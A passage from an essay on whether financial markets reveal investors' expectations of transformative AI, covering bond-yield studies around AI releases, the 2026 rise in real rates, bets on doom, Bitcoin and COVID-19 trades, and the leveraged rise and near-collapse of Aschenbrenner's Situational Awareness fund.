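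In the simplest model, the average release would have reduced expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or nearly 1.5 points over 30 years. Alternatively, it would have reduced the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be strange for investors to become so much more pessimistic about growth, or so much less worried about extinction, because AI was improving faster than expected.

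Andrews and Farboodi therefore discuss other explanations. One is Maresca's, in which good news for shareholders is bad news for many holders of safe bonds. Another is that the gains go to wealthy households, who save much of them and buy bonds. A third is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. That would probably have made insurance against an American default cheaper, but the price of that insurance showed no strong pattern around the releases. None of the three explains why yields fall on good news without rising on bad news. Perhaps the "bad" releases weren't bad news, since they barely reduced forecasters' confidence that human-level AI would arrive by 2040.

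Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another complication. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 releases, about half of them open. Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by roughly 0.1 points around the open ones. Across all the releases, the effect was about zero. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward and those that pushed them back, which counts against the good-news explanation.

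Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors may care about who will profit from it. Björkegren suggests that open models might also lead more firms to borrow and invest. Alternatively, the release dates may have coincided with other news, which is a real risk with so few releases. I am wary of inferring a timeline from any of this, but if the effects are real, investors were not ignoring AI.

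### The rise in real rates

The 30-year real rate has risen a good deal since Chow and colleagues wrote. It averaged 2.58% in December 2025 and 2.66% in April 2026 (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026). It reached 3.02% on 20 August (David Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026) and was about 2.95% on 24 September. In early December, Lange put the 10-year real rate at 2.95% (*10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). The 30-year rate is usually a little higher than the 10-year rate, so it was probably still around 3% or slightly above.

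That is about 1.4 percentage points higher than at the end of 2022. If AI had caused the whole rise, the chance of transformative AI by 2043 would be a little over 20%, according to the table above. But people who follow the bond market disagree about what caused it.

Some of them credit expected growth. Phillips (2026), in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*, reported that by one measure it was the main driver. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through growth expectations, and more to inflation and government deficits, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). A fifth of 1.4 points is about 0.3 points, less than the model predicts for a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

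AI companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres, and they compete with governments for investors' money. In *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, Robertson (2026) linked the highest real borrowing costs in over a decade to bond sales by both. Borrowing on this scale shows that the companies expect AI to be profitable, but not that anyone expects 30% growth, since a railway boom could raise rates in the same way.

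The economist Robin Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, blames the US budget deficit for high yields, because national figures for saving and investment show far more unusual borrowing by the government than by companies. When worries about data-centre permits and regulation sent AI shares down in November, long-term yields barely moved, and Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, argued that they should have fallen if AI had been holding them up. But a few weeks earlier, on 15 October, the 10-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points despite two bad inflation reports, and Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributed the drop to fears about AI. These episodes, one lasting a week and the other a day, are too short to settle whether AI is holding yields up.

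Central-bank policy may also contribute. In early December the two-year Treasury yield was 4.86%, only 0.21 percentage points below the ten-year yield, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Two-year yields depend heavily on what investors expect the Federal Reserve to do, so investors evidently weren't expecting low rates soon. Current policy matters less for a 30-year bond, because most of the bond's term falls after that policy ends.

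The most systematic test covers the years up to the end of 2025, by which time most of the 1.4-point rise had happened. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Estimates of it have risen by about a point since 2020. They added up the changes in these estimates over the three days around each piece of important news. Fiscal news accounted for about 20% of that rise, and news from the Federal Reserve's meetings for none. Around AI releases, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. This method would miss any gradual change in investors' beliefs on days with no big announcement, and such a change may have happened. Still, the results don't support the idea that rates rose because investors came to believe in transformative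 AI, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

### What the bond bet would have paid

The simplest trade Chow and colleagues proposed was to short a fund of long-term inflation-linked Treasury bonds. Bond prices fall when interest rates rise, and a bond's duration is roughly the percentage by which its price falls for each one-point rise. The fund had a duration of 20, so a rise of 1.4 points would cut its price by about 20 × 1.4 = 28%. This method slightly overstates the effect of large rises. For a single payment due in 20 years, a rise in the interest rate from 1.6% to 3.0% cuts the price by 24%.

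A short seller wouldn't have kept all of that, because anyone who borrows a fund's shares owes the lender the income on them. If the bonds earned 2% a year plus 3% for inflation, the seller would have owed about 20% over four years. Interest on the cash from the sale could offset much of this, but small investors often get a poor rate on that cash and also pay fees to borrow the shares.

Even a large profit would be weak evidence about AI, because the trade pays whenever real rates rise, whatever the reason. The 30-year rate rose from −0.4% to 1.6% during 2022, so somebody who shorted the fund that January because they expected transformative AI would have done very well. But Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more plausible causes of the rise. A proper test of timelines would need a bet that pays out on growth itself, and they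 hoped somebody would create a liquid market in GDP-linked bonds, among other things.

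## Bets on doom, Bitcoin, COVID-19 and AI: what can pay and what did

The fourth premise of the retort is that the payoff arrives while the believer can still use the money. A bet on human extinction can't satisfy it, because if the bettor is right, nobody is left to pay or collect. A bet on abundance has a milder form of this problem, because if AI makes everyone enormously rich, the winner gets paid when extra money matters least. Someone could be right about either outcome and never profit from it.

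### Getting paid before the end

One way round this is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. This is in effect a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which nobody will collect if Yudkowsky is right. If p is the chance of doom, he pays back $200 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than the $100 he received when p is above 50%.

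He might have done better with a bank loan, which also goes unpaid if everyone dies. A pessimist who can borrow at less than 5.5% above inflation gets better terms than Caplan's. Bets like this are also hard to make large, because the optimist has to trust someone who expects the world to end to keep enough money to pay.

Chow and colleagues' interest-free $10 loan works the same way. With a 50% chance of extinction, the borrower expects to repay only $5 on average, but the saving comes entirely from the case where the borrower dies. A borrower who survives repays the full $10, so the loan is worth taking only for someone who enjoys spending the money in the meantime.

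That enjoyment may not be worth much. Suppose a woman has $5 million to spend over 50 years, earns no interest on it, and gets half as much out of an extra dollar when her spending doubles. She would normally spend $100,000 a year. If she learns of a 50% chance that everyone will die in five years, her best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year until then and $91,000 a year afterwards if she survives. Compared with sticking to $100,000, this benefits her only about as much as a 3% rise in spending would. If she could earn interest by waiting, the gain would be smaller still.

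A reply to Chow and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum used this to argue that investors who expect AI soon wouldn't bet on it in the bond market. If a machine paid $100 the day after transformative AI arrived, its owner would have no use for the money by then. Nobody should therefore buy it the day before, or the day before that, except in the hope of selling it to a greater fool. These investors would instead spend a little more on themselves. Even billionaires can't spend enough to move interest rates when the world's assets are worth $500 trillion or more, so rates wouldn't change until tens of millions of ordinary savers changed their plans. If so, rates reflect the expectations of well-off savers more than those of the best-informed investors.

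But unlike the machine, a short position in bonds pays as soon as other people change their minds. If money keeps even some of its value afterwards, the backward reasoning also reverses. Traders who expect rates to jump on Friday will short bonds on Thursday, others will try to short them on Wednesday, and rates will rise early. The trade is still partly a bet on public opinion, so somebody can be right about AI and lose because everyone else noticed too late.

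The payoff from borrowing depends less on what other people think. A homeowner with a low-rate 30-year fixed mortgage comes out ahead if interest rates rise or incomes grow very fast, and has had the use of the money if the world ends. But the mortgage hurts a homeowner who loses a job to AI and still owes the bank.

Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes for Marginal Revolution, has asked AI pessimists whether they are short the market. The question is fair for those who expect a slow, visible disaster, but someone who expects a boom until the day AI kills everybody has no reason to short shares and would lose money every year until then. The S&P 500 was still near its record in July 2026, so pessimists who went short in early 2023 would have done badly whether or not their predictions eventually come true. Chow and colleagues think share prices are such a poor guide to AI timelines that trying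 to read them is "simply futile".

### Bitcoin and the pandemic

Other bets pay out in the usual way, and rationalists, the community around LessWrong, say they have won several. In a March 2021 LessWrong post, *The EMH is False*, deluks917 (2021) answered the American Question by arguing that rationalists really are smart but were too modest to bet on their beliefs, and that those who did bet often made a lot of money. The usual examples are Bitcoin and COVID-19.

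LessWrong users were discussing Bitcoin very early, but in a 2018 post Scott Alexander estimated that only 3% to 15% of the community, not including himself, had taken advantage and become somewhat rich. That is probably a far higher share than in the general public. But the invented example in the first section assumed that 80% of people who are right get rich, and the figure for Bitcoin may have been below 15% even among people who had heard the case for buying. A reader who had judged Bitcoin correctly would probably have made no money from it.

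Holding on to Bitcoin was also hard. Its price fell from about $30 to about $2 in 2011, and many people who bought at $1 must have been glad to sell at $20. Buyers also did not have to predict that Bitcoin would succeed. If a $1 coin has a 1% chance of reaching $1,000, it is worth about $10, so a sensible gambler might buy a few. The same reasoning would have justified buying many other coins that are now worthless, and a fair record of such bets would include those purchases too.

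Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose work the original Bitcoin paper cites, made the best-known COVID-19 trade. Before the market fell in February 2020, he bought put options, which give the holder the right to sell at a fixed price and so gain value in a crash. His were cheap because they would pay only after a large fall. American shares then dropped by about a third in five weeks. He made a large profit and wrote that this finally ended his belief in the efficient-market hypothesis. He later reported that he had lost 80% of his paper profits by holding on, and he warned readers that they were hearing from him because he had won.

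A few other people sold shares or went short around the same time. It is less clear that the market had made a mistake. On 20 February Italy had only a handful of known cases, and other countries had contained SARS in 2003. Investors who put the chance of a global disaster at 10% or 20% may have been reasonable. Share prices fell within days once the virus was clearly spreading in Italy and Iran. By then, most of the people who later said they had seen it coming hadn't traded.

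To come out ahead, people who sold before the crash also had to buy back in before prices recovered. A commenter under deluks917's post knew somebody who sold everything in February 2020 and avoided the crash. By March 2021 this person still hadn't bought back in, and had missed a recovery that left a fund of the whole American market up 21% for 2020 and another 9.5% in 2021 to that point.

### Easy money in obscure places

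deluks917's best evidence came from smaller markets. After the November 2020 election, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX offered a token that would pay $1 if Donald Trump was president on 1 February. It traded at 15 to 17 cents until 22 November, and at 5 or 6 cents as late as the start of January. Someone who bet against it at 16 cents risked 84 cents to make 16, a return of 19% in about ten weeks on something close to a certainty.

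The other trade used perpetual futures, contracts that track the price of a coin and never expire. When the contract costs more than the coin, people who have bought it make regular payments to people who have shorted it. A trader who buys the coin and shorts the contract collects these payments whether the price rises or falls. deluks917 expected to make at least 5% a month, which compounds to 80% a year, and thought there was less than a 1% chance that a major exchange would lose its customers' money over a short period.

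FTX, where deluks917 ran the trade, collapsed in November 2022. The collapse doesn't make the estimate absurd, since a trade earning 5% a month is excellent even with a 1% monthly chance of losing everything. But over the 20 months between the post and the collapse, that monthly risk compounds to an 18% chance of losing everything. Traders who had withdrawn their profits did well. The rest were locked out of their accounts, though the bankruptcy eventually repaid most customers in dollars.

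Commenters also found these markets awkward to use. One American tried to bet on the election on Polymarket but never managed to get money into the account. Another spent 15 hours learning how the necessary software worked. A third had co-founded a cryptocurrency fund that made money on 1,081 of its 1,093 trading days, too many to be luck, but still considered the public stock market very hard to beat. This fits the limits-to-arbitrage explanation quite well, because people found real profits mainly where large investors couldn't or wouldn't go.

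The post's evidence on shares was much weaker. deluks917 argued that rationalists should have bought AI companies after AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, beat a champion in 2016, and listed the returns of eight of them over the next five years. On average, they had grown to more than 9 times the original investment, compared with 2 times for the S&P 500. But most of that came from AMD (30 times), Nvidia (15) and Tesla (14). The other five averaged 3.2 times, about the same as a fund of technology shares. Commenters pointed out that hardly anyone used AMD's chips for AI, and one attributed most of Nvidia's rise to cryptocurrency miners and video games. Another observed that pizza lovers could make the same argument about Domino's, whose shares had risen 25-fold in ten years.

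That commenter also proposed a fair test, which is to make 20 independent predictions that particular shares will beat the market over the next year, after allowing for risk, and get at least 15 right. Someone guessing at random would pass about 2% of the time. This is a good standard for one person who announces the test in advance, but if a hundred people try it, about two will pass by luck, and they will be the ones who publicise their results. Picking 20 AI companies wouldn't meet the standard either, because their shares rise and fall together, so the picks amount to only a few independent predictions.

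A fair count of the community's results would cover everyone who made a claim before the outcome was known, including people who bought the wrong coin, shorted the market over some earlier virus, or were right and did nothing. It would compare each person's whole portfolio with an index fund of similar risk. Without such a count, the successes show only that some people beat the market, which would happen even if nobody had any skill. deluks917's own portfolio had more than tripled in a year, mostly because of cryptocurrency, and deluks917 said nobody should expect this to happen again.

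### Owning AI shares

The case for Nvidia looks better now than it did in 2021. The company sells most of the chips that AI developers use, so it earns money long before AI transforms anything, which avoids the problem of the missing payoff. It was worth a little over $300 billion when deluks917 recommended betting on AI, and in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion. deluks917 made that recommendation publicly before the rise, so the charge of hindsight doesn't apply here. Intel was on the same list, but its shares had fallen by October 2025.

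2026 has been rougher. Semiconductor shares had their worst month since 2002 in July, and AI shares sold off again in October. Someone who had owned a broad set of AI companies since 2021 would still have made a lot of money, but that doesn't confirm a forecast of transformative AI, because Nvidia would also have done well if AI had turned out to be only a very useful kind of software.

Many people may own these shares without expecting them to do well. Suppose a programmer thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will wreck her career and AI shares will triple, and a 90% chance that her career will be fine and the shares will lose a quarter of their value. Her expected return is 0.1 × 200% − 0.9 × 25% = −2.5%. She might buy them anyway, as people buy fire insurance, because the money would come when she needed it most. A charity that works on AI safety could reason similarly if it expects to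 need more money when AI is advancing quickly.

Such buyers are hedging, and they push up the price of AI shares even if they think the boom probably won't happen. High prices may therefore overstate how much investors expect from AI. The hedge works only if shareholders survive and can keep the profits.

### The Situational Awareness fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made the largest bet so far on short AI timelines. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting very rapid progress, and then started a hedge fund of the same name, though he had no experience as an investor. The fund opened with about $225 million from backers including the trading firm Jane Street and the Collison brothers, founders of the payments company Stripe, according to The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called*. He invested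 in companies that supply data centres with chips, memory and power, and shorted software companies that he expected AI to hurt.

This went very well for two years. The fund had about $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to Goldman's profile of Aschenbrenner in *Fortune* (2025). It returned 439% in the first half of 2026.

Much of that came from leverage, or investing with borrowed money. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, put the borrowing at three to four dollars for every dollar of the fund's own. At the lower figure, $1 of capital and $3 of debt buy $4 of shares. If the shares fall 10% to $3.60, the fund's stake falls to 60 cents, a loss of 40%. To restore the original ratio of debt to capital, the fund has to sell $1.20 of shares, a third of what it has left. If the shares instead fall 25%, the fund loses all its capital.

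In July some of its main holdings fell by about 30%. Banks demanded more collateral (margin calls), and Aschenbrenner's sales to meet these demands pushed prices down further. Roytburg adds that rival traders worked out what Aschenbrenner owned and shorted it, betting that he would have to sell. On 24 July Aschenbrenner had written to investors that it was a particularly good time to add funds. Six days later he sold most of his listed shares to Ken Griffin's firm Citadel, at more than 10% below the market price. The German bond trade in the first section had the same problem on a far smaller scale. Some of the shares recovered right after the sale, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*.

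In a letter dated 24 November, Aschenbrenner reported a loss of 65% after fees for the third quarter and a gain of 88.5% for the year to the end of September. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the letter first, and Dina's *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (2026) describes it. Together, the two figures imply a gain of 439% in the first half of the year. If $1 invested in January had become G dollars by midyear, then G × 0.35 = 1.885, so G = 5.39. Each investor's result therefore depended almost entirely on when they joined. The table combines these figures with the quarterly returns for 2025 in Varun's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026) and the gain of about 270% up to May that Barchart reported.

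| $100 invested at the start of | Value at the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | about $650 |
| January 2026 | $189 |
| June 2026 | about $50 |
| July 2026 | $35 |

An investor who joined in July would need a gain of 186% to break even. A lot of the money arrived late. At the fund's rate of return, the $1.5 billion from October 2025 would have grown to less than $13 billion by midyear, but reports of the fund's peak size range from over $20 billion to $45 billion. So the fund can be up 88.5% for the year while its investors as a group have lost money. For example, if they had put in $1 billion in January and $5 billion in July, they would have about $3.6 billion left out of $6 billion.

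Aaron Brown, a former head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, thinks the 439% should have worried people. In *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning* (Brown, 2026), he applies a rule that the scientist John Kelly worked out in 1956. Let μ be the average yearly return of a portfolio above the interest on cash, σ its volatility (the typical size of its yearly swings), and f the number of dollars invested for each dollar of capital. Over the long run, wealth grows at a yearly rate of roughly

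μf − σ²f²/2

above the return on cash. The first term is the gain from a bigger bet and the second is the damage from bigger swings, which grows faster. Brown generously assumes μ = 40% and σ = 50%. The best choice is then f = μ/σ² = 1.6, which gives growth of about 17% in half a year. With f = 3, the formula gives only about 8% in a whole year, and with f = 4 the typical investor loses a third of their money every year, despite owning an extraordinarily good portfolio. Brown calculates that at the best leverage a half-year gain of 439% would happen less than once in a century, so he puts it down to luck and to betting far too much.

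The fund's returns are hard to use as evidence about AI. At the end of June, Aschenbrenner had one of the best answers anyone has given to the American Question. A month later he had nearly lost the fund, although nothing in July had shown his forecasts about AI to be wrong. The companies he bet on were still building data centres, and many of his essay's predictions had come true, including the huge rise in spending on AI infrastructure. The fund's early success is still some evidence, because he published the forecast first and anyone could have bought most of the shares. But the claim that spending on data centres would rise is much weaker than the claim that superintelligence is imminent, and investors could profit from the first without believing the second.

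The fund's stake in Anthropic, worth an estimated $5 billion, helped save it. The stake was in private shares, which banks don't accept as collateral, so no bank could force a sale. Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share. The shares closed their first day at $97.17 but traded as low as $73.85 within a week, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026). The fund's published results end before the October sell-off and Anthropic's listing, so its full-year return could be quite different.

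Aschenbrenner has stopped borrowing and shorting for now and is hiring a chief risk officer, though Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* describes talks with banks about borrowing again. He now expects superintelligence in 2028 and expects Nvidia to lose value before then.
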